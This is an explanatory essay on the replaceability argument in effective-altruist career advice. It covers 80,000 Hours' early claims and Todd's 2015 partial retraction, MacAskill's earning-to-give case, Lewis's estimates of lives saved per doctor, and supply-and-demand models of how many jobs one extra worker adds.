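# Replaceability in effective-altruist career advice and AI safety

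## The argument that someone else would have done the job

Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to work out how they can help others most, and then try to do it. For many of them, their working life is the largest thing they have to give. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that Benjamin Todd and the philosopher William MacAskill started in 2011 when they were about to graduate from Oxford, gives free career advice. Its name is the length of a typical career, which Todd worked out on the podcast EconTalk (2026) as 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years.

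In its early years, the charity 80,000 Hours became known for promoting earning to give, which means taking a better-paid job to donate more. It later turned towards AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. In 2025 it made the risks of AI its main concern, because its staff thought companies might plausibly build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) by 2030. Advice on either path depends on how much of what a person achieves at work would have happened without them.

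Todd gave the simplest version of the replaceability argument in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), where he also apologised for the charity's having oversimplified it. Suppose a surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had never taken the post, someone else probably would have, and that person would have operated on many of the same patients. So by taking the job she saves fewer than 100 additional lives.

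In his blog post *Replaceability* (2012), Jeff Kaufman describes a surgeon who does two life-saving operations a week, 45 weeks a year, from the age of 25 to 70, saving about 4,000 lives. To match her, a donor would have to give $200,000 a year for forty years to the charity that the evaluator GiveWell ranked highest at the time. Kaufman then supposes that she tires of the job and retires at 47. Her colleagues work somewhat longer hours until the hospital hires a replacement, and other surgeons save the 2,000 people she would have saved by staying.

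*Just what is making a difference*, an early 80,000 Hours post now marked as out of date, gives an extreme version of the argument. It argues that careers with an ethical reputation attract many applicants. If one drops out, another takes the place, and because the competition is so strong, the replacement is likely to be almost as good. The post concludes that unless a person has very special talents, the difference they would make in such a career is "almost zero".

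### Direct and counterfactual impact

Direct impact is the good a person visibly does in a job, before anyone asks what would have happened without them. Todd also calls it tangible impact. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if the person takes the job and what would have happened if they had not. The ratio of the two is the counterfactual share:

counterfactual share = counterfactual impact ÷ direct impact

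In the podcast episode *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd gives the example of a doctor who does a hundred operations and saves a hundred lives. Without this doctor, ninety of those patients would still have survived and ten would have died. The doctor's direct impact is 100 lives and the counterfactual impact is 10, so the counterfactual share is 10%. This share ranges from zero for someone fully replaceable to 100% for someone irreplaceable.

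Todd calls the ratio the "replaceability factor". His interviewer, Arden Koehler, pointed out that this name is awkward, because a more replaceable person has a lower factor. The topic page on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, has a similar problem. It measures replaceability by how much the results would vary if the next most likely candidate held the post, which, read literally, gives the highest score to the people who are hardest to replace. Here replaceability has its everyday sense, the degree to which a job's results would have happened anyway, so high replaceability goes with a low counterfactual share.

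A person's counterfactual impact can be negative. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* gives the example of a bystander at an accident who pushes the paramedics aside and performs CPR. The patient lives but suffers permanent spinal damage, which the paramedics would have avoided. The bystander's direct impact is saving a life, but their counterfactual impact is the injury.

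Even when only a small share of someone's impact is counterfactual, that share can be enormous. On EconTalk, Todd described David Nalin, who found that patients dehydrated by cholera and diarrhoea could drink a solution with the right concentration of salt instead of needing a drip. Todd thought somebody else would have found this out eventually, so Nalin's contribution was to bring the discovery forward. But Todd roughly recalled that the treatment has cut child deaths by millions a year, so bringing it forward even slightly is worth a great deal.

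Gregory Lewis, who practised as a doctor in the UK, tried to measure this share for medicine in 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save?*. He first estimated medicine's total contribution to longer and healthier lives and divided it by the number of doctors, which gave about 70 lives per UK doctor over a career. He then compared countries by their number of doctors and their burden of ill health, measured in DALYs (disability-adjusted life years, a measure of healthy life lost to illness or early death). His fitted curve drops steeply up to about 50 doctors per 100,000 people and is almost flat at the UK's level of 300. On that curve, a 301st doctor prevents 5 DALYs a year, or 200 over forty years. At 30 DALYs to a life, that is about seven lives, or 10% of the 70-life average, which happens to be the same share as in Todd's made-up case.

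Lewis then cut the figure further. Rich countries have more doctors but are also healthier for other reasons, and when he controlled for wealth, education and similar factors, the effect halved and was no longer statistically significant. He reduced it again to account for the work of nurses and other staff, and again because medical schools have a nearly fixed number of places, so a person who does not apply leaves a place for another applicant. His final estimate was perhaps one or two lives saved per career. Todd's more recent figure on EconTalk was about one life for every ten years of work, which he thought could be off by a factor of ten.

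These numbers are weak evidence on replaceability in the narrow sense. They rest on a correlation across some 200 countries, and most of the fall from 70 to seven comes from diminishing returns. When a doctor leaves, the remaining doctors pick up the most urgent work, and only the least urgent goes undone. Only the correction for medical school places concerns whether another candidate would have become a doctor instead. Lewis guessed that this correction should at least halve the estimate, but gave no data.

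### MacAskill's case for philanthropy

MacAskill (2013) gave the argument its fullest academic treatment in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, a philosophy paper published online that year and in print in 2014. MacAskill (2011) had already used the same arguments. The 2013 paper argues against the common view that charity work is the most ethical career because it "makes a difference". It defends what MacAskill calls the Weak Claim, that a person who wants to do good typically does better to take a higher-paid, morally innocuous job and donate money than to work in the charity sector. He calls a job morally innocuous if there is no strong reason against it other than its consequences, and his examples include engineering, pharmacy and actuarial work. His Strong Claim extends the advice to some morally controversial jobs. He ranks careers by how much altruistic reason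 a person has to choose them, and leaves open what anyone is obliged to do.

MacAskill's example is Sophie, a graduate with two offers. She can work as a doctor for a charity in the developing world for an average of $50,000 a year, or take a job that pays an average of $150,000, give away two thirds, and live on the same $50,000. He gives four reasons to think she would do more good by taking the second offer.

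Sophie's $100,000 a year pays for two charity workers, one of whom does the job she would have done. As a donor she can also choose the very best organisation, where she would be unlikely to end up as an employee. MacAskill cites research on health in poor countries which found that the best programmes produce 60 times as much benefit as the median one for the same resources. Over thirty years, new evidence will probably change her mind about which cause matters most, and she can redirect her donations much more easily than her career.

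The fourth reason is replaceability. Suppose Sophie would save ten lives a week as a charity doctor. Charity jobs are highly competitive, so if she turns this one down, somebody else will take it. If the charity selects well, that person will be slightly less good and save nine, so Sophie makes a difference of one life a week, a counterfactual share of 10%. If she takes a lucrative job and donates instead, she also replaces someone, but that person would probably have given away very little, so nearly all the good her donations do is additional. Kaufman made the same point in *Replaceability*, calling it a big reason that earning to give is sensible.

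MacAskill treats these reasons as multiplying one another, and he gives estimates for three of them that he calls conservative. A typical graduate could fund two charity workers, each of whom could work for a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one the graduate would have joined. Half the benefit of the graduate's own charity job would have happened anyway. If that job does one unit of good, taking it adds only half a unit, while donating adds 2 × 10 = 20 units. He concludes that the typical graduate makes 40 times as much difference by giving.

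Replaceability accounts for a factor of two in that 40. Without it the donor is still ahead by a factor of 20, and a factor of 10 would be enough to make the case. As MacAskill's formula shows, the importance of replaceability depends on what sort of charity job the person could get.

| Counterfactual share in the charity job | Donor's advantage if the donations go to a charity ten times better | Donor's advantage if the charity job is already at one of the best organisations |
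|---|---|---|
| 100% (irreplaceable) | 20 times | 2 times |
| 50% (MacAskill's figure) | 40 times | 4 times |
| 10% (Sophie's figure) | 200 times | 20 times |

Replaceability therefore hardly affects the choice between a lucrative job and an average charity. It can decide the choice for somebody with an offer from an organisation as good as any they would fund, particularly if the salary from the lucrative job would pay for only one worker. The people who later asked whether to work in AI safety were closer to this second case.

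Lewis's own figures are a rough check on the general idea. He estimated that he saved about 0.1 lives in his first year as a junior doctor. He also gave away around £10,000, half of it to global health charities. At GiveWell's later figure of about $5,000 per life, that half saved about 1.6 lives, more than ten times as many as his medical work, on a modest salary and without a change of job. The ratio depends almost entirely on how little it costs to save a life in poor countries.

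MacAskill also counts donations as almost wholly additional, but the same question applies to them. The EA Forum's topic page discusses whether someone else would have filled a charity's funding gap. Similarly, 80,000 Hours argues that because total giving is a roughly constant fraction of national income, £1,000 that a fundraiser raises for one charity would probably have gone to another eventually. Sophie gives money that her replacement would have kept, so the worry about fundraisers doesn't apply to her. The worry about funding gaps does apply if a large donor is ready to fill them.

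### What the argument assumes

To get from "someone else would have done it" to "so taking the job achieves little", four things have to hold:

- Someone else would fill the post if the person turned it down.
- The runner-up, the candidate next in line, would do the job nearly as well.
- The runner-up would do little of value if they did not get the post.
- The difference that one person makes is the right thing to measure.

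Sophie's result depends heavily on these assumptions. If there is a one in five chance that nobody else suitable would take the post, the expected difference she makes rises from one life a week to 2.8. If the runner-up would save five lives a week instead of nine, it rises to five. It also rises to five if the runner-up is as good as MacAskill supposes but, with Sophie in the post, would save four lives a week at another charity.

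MacAskill's evidence that someone else would fill the post, and do the job well, is that charity jobs are highly competitive. Competition shows that many people want a job, but it is much weaker evidence that many could do it. Even with a long list of applicants, the best could be much better than the next.

He says almost nothing in the main text about the runner-up's other options. In footnote 7 he concedes that replacement can be considerably more complex than he describes, depending on the facts, but he sets the complications aside because they do not affect "the basic philosophical point". That is fair if the point is only that direct and counterfactual impact differ, but the size of the 40-fold estimate depends on those facts. The two workers Sophie funds would also have been doing something else, and if that was valuable, the estimate is too high. Todd (2012), in the thesis *Which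 ethical careers make a difference?*, had already objected to the comparison with a single replacement because each replacement leads to another.

The assumption about what to measure is a moral one, so hiring data cannot settle it. MacAskill defends it modestly, arguing that every moral theory should count making a difference as one important consideration, and that it often turns out to be the dominant one in choosing a career. Cholbi (2020), in *The ethics of choosing careers and jobs*, rejects the stronger view that people must choose the work that does the most good. He argues that career choices are often bound up with a person's identity, and that requiring people to maximise the good in them asks too much, as it would in marriage. He proposes instead a fair share standard, under which a job must let people do their part to benefit others or address injustice. Someone could accept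 this standard and still use MacAskill's ranking to choose among the jobs that meet it. But by that standard, it is far from obvious that a nurse has done less than her part because another nurse was available.

Ordinary moral judgement may be closer to MacAskill's view on this. The psychology paper *If not me, then who?* presents a model which predicts that people hold someone more responsible for an outcome when that person would have been harder to replace. This prediction does not show that such judgements are correct.

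The reasoning also fails if too many people follow it at once. Each of the UK's roughly 210,000 doctors could correctly conclude that their own departure would cause few deaths, but it would be a catastrophe if they all left. Lewis acknowledges in a note that his estimate assumes nothing else changes, and that if everyone who wanted to become a doctor took his advice, one more doctor would soon do a great deal of good. MacAskill makes the same point about charity workers, farmers and train drivers.

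## What 80,000 Hours retracted and what it kept

In his July 2015 article, Todd withdrew part of the replaceability argument and defended the rest. He also claimed that he and his colleagues had always been highly uncertain about the argument's importance. Early writing by 80,000 Hours only partly supports this claim.

### The early posts

In its bluntest early post, 80,000 Hours put the difference most people would make in a competitive ethical career at "almost zero". Todd probably wrote that post, since its story about pushing paramedics aside is credited to "Ben" in *The replaceability effect*, which 80,000 Hours published in March 2012.

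80,000 Hours' *The Road Less Travelled* (2012) argues more mildly that replaceability "often" makes conventional ethical careers a poor choice for someone who wants the most impact, and that work nobody else would do is better. Its example is treating neglected tropical diseases, which had drawn little attention because they rarely affect westerners, even though drug companies were giving the treatments away and distribution cost only 50p per person per year. The post uses the same reasoning to support professional philanthropy, an early name for earning to give, because many people accept low pay to get ethical jobs while very few high earners give away much of their income.

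*The replaceability effect* applies the argument to harmful work. Its author imagines becoming an investment banker and donating half the salary. If they turned the job down, someone else would take it and probably give very little, since the top 20% of spenders donate about 0.4% of what they spend. The author concludes that the harm of taking the job is "somewhat less than it first appears", but calls this a rough sketch, accepts that some harm remains, and advises against such a job unless a person can do something pretty good with it.

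The author also considers two complications that Todd later counted as reasons for doubt. The person who gets the job may be better at it than the runner-up, and the runner-up will take some other job and displace someone else, which starts a displacement chain. The author plays both down because banking is so competitive. That may be right for a job at a bank, where the runner-up probably wouldn't have done much good elsewhere, but it would be a much bigger assumption for a job at a charity, where the runner-up probably wants to help people too.

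Todd cites his 2012 master's thesis as evidence that he had doubts early on, and it supports him. In it, he calls the comparison with a single replacement the "Simple Analysis", criticises it for ignoring the rest of the chain, and develops a "Sophisticated Analysis". But the "almost zero" post gave readers the Simple Analysis. Todd and a colleague, Farquhar, also used replaceability in public. In *Debate between 80,000 hours and a socialist*, a listener complains that their opponent avoided engaging with their arguments, "especially replaceability".

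Todd also said that replaceability had never played a big part in 80,000 Hours' online career guide. *The difference between true and tangible impact*, an older page of the guide, mostly supports this. It does tell readers that if they turn down a job, somebody else will usually take it, and that the overall effect will be "more or less the same". But it also warns that the true impact of a choice is usually very hard to assess, and recommends rules of thumb instead, such as finding work one is likely to excel at and choosing neglected causes.

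### The July 2015 article

Todd still thought the surgeon argument was a good one, but he doubted its relevance to choices between real jobs, where he often saw people misuse it. Some people considering a job that others thought harmful, for example in certain parts of finance, so that they could donate, campaign or build skills, told themselves that the harm didn't matter because someone else would do it anyway. Others considered working at a high-impact nonprofit but decided that they would achieve little because someone else would take the post.

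80,000 Hours now rejected both conclusions in most circumstances. The replaceability argument establishes only that counterfactual impact is smaller than direct impact, and leaves open how much smaller. If the counterfactual share is 50%, half of a large benefit is still large, and so is half of a large harm. Todd gave three reasons for not assuming that the share is tiny:

- The employer may be unable to hire anyone else at the same salary, in which case the person isn't replaceable at all.
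- The person who gets the offer is the top candidate, and may be much better than the runner-up. Organisations often told the charity that they found it really hard to hire.
- The runner-up is now free to work at another organisation that does good, and this has ripple effects that are hard to trace.

He offered no data on how often any of these holds, but he didn't need any to show that people couldn't be confident of a low share. For harmful jobs, he also raised moral objections, including that most non-consequentialist theories forbid harming someone even if somebody else is about to do it.

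He advised people to research the particular job, for instance by asking the employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you. Failing that, people should rely on factors that matter whatever the share turns out to be: personal fit, whether the organisation does high-impact work, and career capital, meaning the skills, connections and reputation that help a person later on.

Todd admitted that the charity had sometimes presented a "misleadingly simple view". It had suggested that people need only compare themselves with whoever would otherwise take the job, and that their impact would typically be near zero. It had also used this view to partly defend potentially harmful jobs. He said people had been confusing the good they did directly with the difference they made, but the full implications of thinking about counterfactuals were hard to spell out. The charity had to choose between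 leaving people with the cruder idea, which sometimes gave more accurate answers, and teaching them the better idea in a form that sometimes misled them. He now thought it might have been better not to draw attention to replaceability.

He also apologised for the delay. The charity had known for some time that people were misusing the argument, but he had wanted to publish an updated analysis first and never made it a priority. He feared the delay had left some people too discouraged to take jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself.

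Todd kept the distinction between direct and counterfactual impact, and the criticism that most advice on social-impact careers covers only direct impact. He also kept replaceability as an argument for earning to give, because few people donate 30% or more of their income.

But he now called this a relatively weak argument. He thought it mattered more that some people are unusually good at earning money, that donors can switch to whichever cause is most pressing, that good research exists on where money does the most good, and that well-paid work often builds career capital. This fits MacAskill's own numbers, in which replaceability contributed only a factor of two to the 40-fold advantage of donating.

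### Todd's four factors

The 2015 article ended with Todd hoping to write an explanation of how to analyse replaceability in typical decisions. Five years later he gave a spoken version in the podcast by Koehler and colleagues. He said that he had kept very rough notes on the subject for many years without ever getting them fit to release. He hoped that hearing how complicated the analysis was would discourage people from relying on the argument too heavily. To estimate the counterfactual share of a job, he considers four factors:

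- Diminishing returns: an extra worker in a crowded field does less good than the average one, as Lewis found for doctors. A small start-up can be the other way round, because an extra person lets everyone specialise.
- Supply and demand: when one more person is willing to do a job, pay falls slightly and employers hire slightly more people. The increase is usually between zero and one whole worker, and Todd guessed 0.5 on average.
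- Impact that pay doesn't reflect: some surgeons and academics are much better than colleagues on the same salary scale, so their employers get extra impact that they don't pay for.
- Spillovers: whoever would otherwise have taken the job goes and does something else, and the value of that counts too.

Todd didn't give a formula, but these factors might combine as follows. Suppose an extra worker achieves 80% as much as the average one, and taking the job adds half a worker to the field. The person who takes the job then has 40% of the average worker's impact. In the other half of cases, they displace another candidate. If that candidate's next job is a quarter as valuable as the average worker's, the share rises to just over 50%. It rises further if the person who took the job is unusually good for the pay.

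Supply-and-demand effects and spillovers partly offset each other. Taking a job that somebody else would certainly have done frees that person to do something useful, while if nobody else would have done it, all of the job's impact is additional. Koehler pointed out that the offset depends on there being other good jobs left for the displaced person. Todd agreed but thought that such a person could at least earn to give.

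### How much a 50% correction matters

Todd also explained why the charity doesn't stress replaceability when it helps people compare careers. He called it "a relatively small correction" that might reduce a person's impact by 50% or so, while the other uncertainties are much larger. He added that its effect in a particular case is very hard to work out, whereas more career capital is obviously better. He also thought that the advice already allows for replaceability, because the charity recommends fields that are short of skilled people. People in those fields try to take it into account when they estimate how useful an extra worker would be, so taking off another 50% would count it twice.

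This is a good reason to spend little time on replaceability when one option looks ten times better than another, but a factor of two can easily decide between close options. Suppose one job has a direct impact of 100 and a counterfactual share of 40%, and another has a direct impact of 70 and a share of 80%. The first looks better, but its counterfactual impact is 40 and the second's is 56. If both shares were 50%, the correction would cancel out. The difference between the shares is therefore what matters, and it may well be large when someone compares a popular nonprofit job with earning to give.

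This difference can still matter despite the large uncertainties that Todd mentions. If both jobs are in the same field, doubt about how important the field is affects them equally and doesn't help anyone choose between them.

The 50% figure is also weakly supported. Todd used it as a guess for the correction as a whole, the average effect of supply and demand, and the worst case of a candidate who is twice as good as the next. Koehler called the supply-and-demand figure "suspiciously convenient". The correction was far larger in medicine, which the 2015 article cites as an example of the detailed analysis required. Lewis's final estimate is less than 3% of his starting figure, mostly because of diminishing returns, which Todd counts as part of replaceability.

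His best reply would be that the charity steers people away from crowded fields like medicine, so those who follow its advice need a smaller correction. That seems plausible, but it would mean the 50% applies only to people who already allowed for diminishing returns when they chose their field.

### The advice in 2026

By 2026, 80,000 Hours wrote little about replaceability under that name. Its topic archive that year listed nine items on replaceability, the newest of them the 2020 podcast, and 321 on personal fit. The word doesn't appear in the titles of the career guide's fifteen parts or of the AI career pages, though one of those pages is about whether to work at a frontier AI company, a choice where people can still ask whether someone else would do the job.

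80,000 Hours has kept the underlying idea. Part 2 of its guide, *Can one person make a difference?*, opens with the claim that many of the ways people most often try to do good have less impact than they might think. Its article on counterfactuals is more explicit. There, 80,000 Hours aims to judge impact against what would have happened otherwise, though it admits this is often very difficult. The main lesson it draws is that people should look for neglected issues, career paths and strategies, because in a crowded area someone else would probably have done the same thing soon afterwards. *The Road Less Travelled* gave almost the same advice fourteen years earlier. But 80,000 Hours no longer infers that most people in ordinary ethical careers make almost no difference.

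The article also suggests ways to become less replaceable. For example, a journalist could spend 10% of their time on important topics that others in the same job wouldn't normally write about. Taking a job that someone else would do equally well can also be worthwhile, because it frees them to do something else. This advice applies Todd's spillover factor.

The article is less careful about replaceability in its example of a personal assistant. If a great assistant saves a researcher an extra 10% of their time, the charity counts this as 10% of the researcher's impact. But if a replacement would have saved 8%, the first assistant adds only 2%.

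In his May 2026 EconTalk interview, Todd said that if someone didn't go to medical school, another person would take their place. He added that this "doesn't mean you are having no impact", since the school presumably chose the person it thought would make the better doctor. He reasoned about Jeff Bezos much as he did about Nalin. In a winner-take-all market, somebody else would have done much the same later, but at that scale even a slight speed-up could be significant.

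Todd still recommended earning to give for people whom it suits, but only in work that is morally neutral or better. His example was Fred Mulder, who considered social work, thought he would be terrible at it, and instead became an art dealer after finding a chest of Picasso prints in Paris. Mulder's donations let tens of people take charity jobs they couldn't otherwise have got. This is the argument from comparative advantage that Todd had called stronger in 2015, and it doesn't depend on who would have sold the prints if Mulder hadn't.

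### People the argument discouraged

The simple version spread well beyond the charity's own posts. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, says it is commonly listed as a "core idea" of effective altruism and used to excuse jobs in unethical industries, and he thinks its importance tends to be extremely exaggerated. Koehler, by then a researcher at 80,000 Hours, told Todd in 2020 that replaceability was one of the first concepts she had associated with the movement. *The Bittersweetness of Replaceability*, an EA Forum post from two weeks before Todd's apology, describes how the idea can make efforts to improve the world feel "Sisyphean". It also describes a cheerful side to the idea, since people are replaceable only if many others are pursuing worthwhile goals fairly well.

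The problem continued after the 2015 article. A coach who had worked with about a dozen effective-altruist leaders later complained on the EA Forum that replaceability was a main cause of imposter syndrome and indecision in the movement. Clients asked themselves whether anyone in the world might be better at the role and, if so, whether taking it could be seriously bad for the world. The worry seemed likely to affect people in leadership positions most, and it could last long after someone had taken a job. The coach acknowledged that 80,000 Hours had tried to correct the misconception long before, and asked it to try again with worked examples.

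This is one coach's impression, and people who seek coaching may well doubt themselves more than most. Nobody seems to have counted how many applicants the argument has put off. But the clients were clearly mistaken to compare themselves with the best person imaginable rather than the person the employer would otherwise have hired.

A job offer is some evidence that the recipient was the best candidate, since the employer has usually compared the applicants. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, another forum post, advises people who receive an offer to assume that they were. It gives the example of a fundraiser who brings in $1 million where the next-best candidate might have raised $800,000. The fundraiser's counterfactual share is only 20%, but the charity still has $200,000 it wouldn't otherwise have had.

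## Whether the post would be filled without you

When a fundraiser brings in $1 million and the next-best candidate would have brought in $800,000, the fundraiser's counterfactual share is 20% only if the charity would otherwise have hired that candidate. If the charity would have left the post empty, the share is 100%.

In 2014, MacAskill and Todd asked Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan what mainstream economics implies about replaceability, specifically how many more jobs of a given type are created, on average, when one more person joins the pool of workers for them. In 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, he answers that the number is usually between zero and one, but varies too much between industries for a single figure to cover them all.

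### How many jobs one extra worker adds

He starts from the textbook model of supply and demand, in which many employers compete for many workers who are about equally skilled but differ in the lowest pay they would accept. As in Todd's supply-and-demand factor, one more willing worker lowers pay very slightly, so employers hire a few more people. Some existing workers also leave for other work. Pay stops falling once these two responses have made room for the newcomer.

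O'Keeffe-O'Donovan shows this with diagrams, but the algebra is short if the supply and demand lines are straight. Let d be the number of extra people employers would hire for each $1,000 fall in pay, and s the number of existing workers who would leave. If pay falls by p thousand dollars, then:

d × p + s × p = 1, so p = 1 ÷ (s + d)

jobs added = d × p = d ÷ (s + d)

The newcomer displaces existing workers for the rest, s ÷ (s + d). Here are three cases:

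| Extra hires per $1,000 fall in pay (d) | Workers who leave per $1,000 fall (s) | Fall in pay after one person joins | Jobs added | Workers displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | $50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 30 | $25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 10 | $25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Economists usually measure these responses as elasticities, the percentage change in the number of workers when pay changes by 1%. The ratio works equally well with elasticities, which is how Kuhn uses it. The newcomer adds no jobs if employers don't respond to pay at all, and one full job if they would hire any number of people at the current pay.

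These figures are averages, since nobody can create a quarter of a job. In O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's example, a newcomer lowers the market wage from $15.01 to $15.00. If this has a 50% chance of leading an employer to hire someone who had just missed out, the newcomer adds half a job on average.

He accepts that most employers wouldn't notice one more person looking for work. Following the economist Raj Chetty, he supposes that employers don't adjust until their current arrangement costs them enough to matter. But an employer that has ignored many newcomers may be about to adjust. Suppose employers ignore 99 newcomers and open 50 posts when the hundredth arrives. A newcomer who doesn't know their place in line has a 1 in 100 chance of causing 50 jobs, which again averages half a job.

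The answer changes if one employer dominates a field, because that employer has to consider how each hire affects the pay of everyone else it employs. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan expects a newcomer to add slightly more jobs in this case than in a competitive market. But if supply and demand are straight lines, a newcomer adds fewer, d ÷ (s + 2d), which is a third of a job when supply and demand respond equally to pay. This is because a dominant employer cuts pay more and expands less than competing employers would.

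### What economists know about the responses

The formula is only useful if you know s and d, and O'Keeffe-O'Donovan admits that economists mostly don't know them for particular industries. To trace how employers respond to pay, researchers need an event that changes the supply of workers and nothing else, and such events are rare. The best-known studies measure how total employment responds to tax and welfare reforms, and find elasticities between 0.13 and 0.45. These estimates mostly concern whether people work at all, whereas someone choosing between banking and consulting can switch far more easily.

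The few narrower studies disagree widely. One estimated the elasticity of the supply of nurses to a single hospital at between 1.3 and 3.8, while a later one put it at 0.1. If the hospital's elasticity of demand for nurses were 0.5, an extra nurse would add 0.83 jobs with a supply elasticity of 0.1 but only 0.12 with one of 3.8. The possible range is 0 to 1. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan thinks it implausible that jobseekers will find a study of the market they are about to enter, so they have to make a best guess from how the industry works.

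The model also measures employment only by the number of workers. If pay falls, employers may give existing staff more hours instead of hiring, so the industry's output can grow without new jobs.

### Capped professions and transferable skills

The clearest cases of replaceability are professions that restrict entry. The UK has a nearly fixed number of training places for barristers and doctors each year, and more suitable applicants than places. One more applicant therefore changes who gets a place but adds almost no jobs. Such restrictions may be common. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan cites research which found that 29% of American workers needed a government licence for their job in 2006, and that they earned 15% more than similar workers without one. He takes the higher pay as a sign that licensing keeps people out.

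A floor on pay has the same effect. In the Asian garment industry, the minimum wage keeps pay above the level at which everyone who wants a job could find one. Another willing worker can't push pay down, so employers have no reason to hire more people, and one more person is left looking for work.

O'Keeffe-O'Donovan puts banking and consultancy below 0.5. An investment banker can move to another part of finance fairly easily, or to accounting or consulting with more effort, so workers leave readily when pay falls. The figure also depends on how narrowly one defines the market. A single small bank has to pay the going rate to attract anyone, so an extra applicant adds almost nothing to its headcount, even if they add something to finance as a whole.

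### Charities and their budgets

He puts charity work between 0.5 and 1. The skills are not especially rare, but he expects people who choose such work to want it strongly and to stay when pay falls. He credits Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent AI safety researcher, with the point that people weigh the good a job does as well as its pay. In rough notes on choosing between direct work and donating, Christiano (2013) wrote that he had seen many people turn down at least double the salary for a career they enjoyed. Such people barely respond to a small change in pay, so s is small and the share of a job added is large.

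This range assumes that charities' pay falls when more people want to work for them. Most charities advertise a post at a stated salary and choose one person from the applicants. If the salary stays fixed, an extra applicant creates no post, and the charity is in the same position as the garment factory. A long queue of good applicants at the advertised salary suggests that pay isn't adjusting. MacAskill relied on this kind of competition when he argued that someone else would take Sophie's job. Where he is right about the queue, the number of jobs added is probably near zero, and O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's range fits only charities that adjust their pay or struggle to find suitable people.

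A fixed budget and a fixed pay scale together work like a cap on places. A charity with $500,000 for salaries that pays everyone $50,000 employs ten people, whoever applies, unless someone offers to work for less. A person who accepts $25,000 frees half a salary for another post. If the charity instead let pay fall and spent the savings on staff, a 1% cut would pay for 1% more people, so its elasticity of demand for staff would be one. With an elasticity of supply of 0.5 among its workers, one more willing person would then add about two thirds of a job.

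### Threshold hiring

Some employers don't have a fixed number of posts. Kuhn's example is Jane Street, a trading firm popular with people who were earning to give. He says it hires as many qualified people as it can find, so taking a job there doesn't stop anyone else from getting one. He admits this may not be rational, since the firm ought to spend more on recruiting. But he thinks people with technical skills are so scarce that even much higher pay might not attract more of them, and that profitable firms can get away with being somewhat irrational. His evidence is his own experience in software and finance, which he calls "highly anecdotal".

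O'Keeffe-O'Donovan adds the example of GiveWell, which has said it struggles to recruit people who meet its very specific criteria. He concludes that someone who takes a job there increases its staff by close to one person. He expects such cases to be relatively rare among junior jobs and more common as people specialise. A year later, 80,000 Hours made the less cautious claim that skilled jobs often go unfilled when someone turns them down.

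A commenter called Paul, apparently Christiano, objected under Kuhn's post that employers choose their hiring thresholds. A trading firm wants anyone who will make it money. As more people enter finance, the next recruit makes a firm less money, so firms slowly raise their thresholds, and they lower them when people leave. Somebody who joins Jane Street therefore adds one person to the firm but makes it slightly harder for others to get into the sector. He expected the net effect to be much closer to the ordinary supply-and-demand answer.

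The objection is persuasive for finance, where traders compete for the same profits. It is weaker for an organisation like GiveWell, which has few competitors and more useful work than its staff can do. Even there, a good recruit might lead managers to be choosier next time.

Management time can also limit hiring. Christiano points out in his notes that managing, training and coordinating people uses resources, so an organisation may be unable to take on everyone it could afford. A recruit who does two thirds as much work as a colleague is then worth much less than two thirds of that colleague, and may not be worth hiring at all. An organisation in this position can advertise constantly and reject most applicants, as a threshold employer would, while having only a few places to offer.

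Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell, planned to hire research analysts in 2018 and to put particular effort into training and mentoring them. Luke Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* describes the recruiting round as one of the organisation's top priorities that year. The search ran from February to December and ended with five hires.

The number of hires doesn't show how replaceable those five people were. Each added about one researcher if only five applicants were good enough, but almost nothing that year if managers had time to train only five and a sixth applicant was nearly as good. In later years, a recruit who learns to manage others makes room for more hires. Open Philanthropy hoped that its new analysts would become core contributors, so the first few may have added more than their own research.

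Christiano suggests that a candidate ask an employer about its marginal hire, the weakest person it would still take on, and whether that person suits the job better than the candidate. An employer can answer this more easily than it can say how much money it would accept instead of the candidate. But the candidate won't learn from the answer whether the employer is short of good people or of managers, so the candidate also needs to ask what would happen to the vacancy.

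### The average doctor and the extra doctor

Lewis's work on doctors is the best-known attempt to put numbers on this for a real profession. 80,000 Hours published the first version in 2012, with a section on replaceability that was mostly Todd's work. Lewis first estimated what an average doctor achieves, using figures from John Bunker, who had drawn on medical trials for the most common diseases to estimate how much longer and healthier medicine makes people's lives. Lewis counted a net gain of 4.5 years of life per person, plus 2.5 years for relief from disability. For a UK population of 62.6 million and about 172,000 doctors, this comes to roughly 2,600 QALYs (quality-adjusted life years, or years of healthy life) per doctor, which he likened to saving 90 lives.

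He then asked what one more doctor would add, and tried three methods:

- A curve fitted to life expectancy and the number of doctors per head across countries gave 950 QALYs over a career.
- A regression on OECD countries, which allowed for national income and health spending, gave 670. The effect of doctors in it was not statistically significant.
- World Health Organization data on ill health gave 645 DALYs averted, which he treated as roughly equivalent.

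He settled on about 760, or 25 lives. The fall from 2,600 reflects only diminishing returns.

Todd then used the supply-and-demand model to estimate how many doctors are added when one more person is willing to work in medicine. He assumed an elasticity of 0.5 for employers and 0.75 for workers, and concluded that the number is 0.6.

He seems to have swapped the share of jobs added with the share displaced. With those elasticities, the share added is 0.5 ÷ (0.75 + 0.5), or 0.4, and the share displaced is 0.6. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan later called 0.6 "very reasonable", but only because he expected the two elasticities to be similar, which would give 0.5.

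The slip has a modest effect on the final estimate because Todd assumed that new doctors displace weaker ones, who achieve about 55% as much as the average. This assumption raised his 0.6 to about 0.8 and gave a final estimate of 600 QALYs, or 20 lives. Applied to the correct figure of 0.4, it gives 0.67, or about 510 QALYs and 17 lives.

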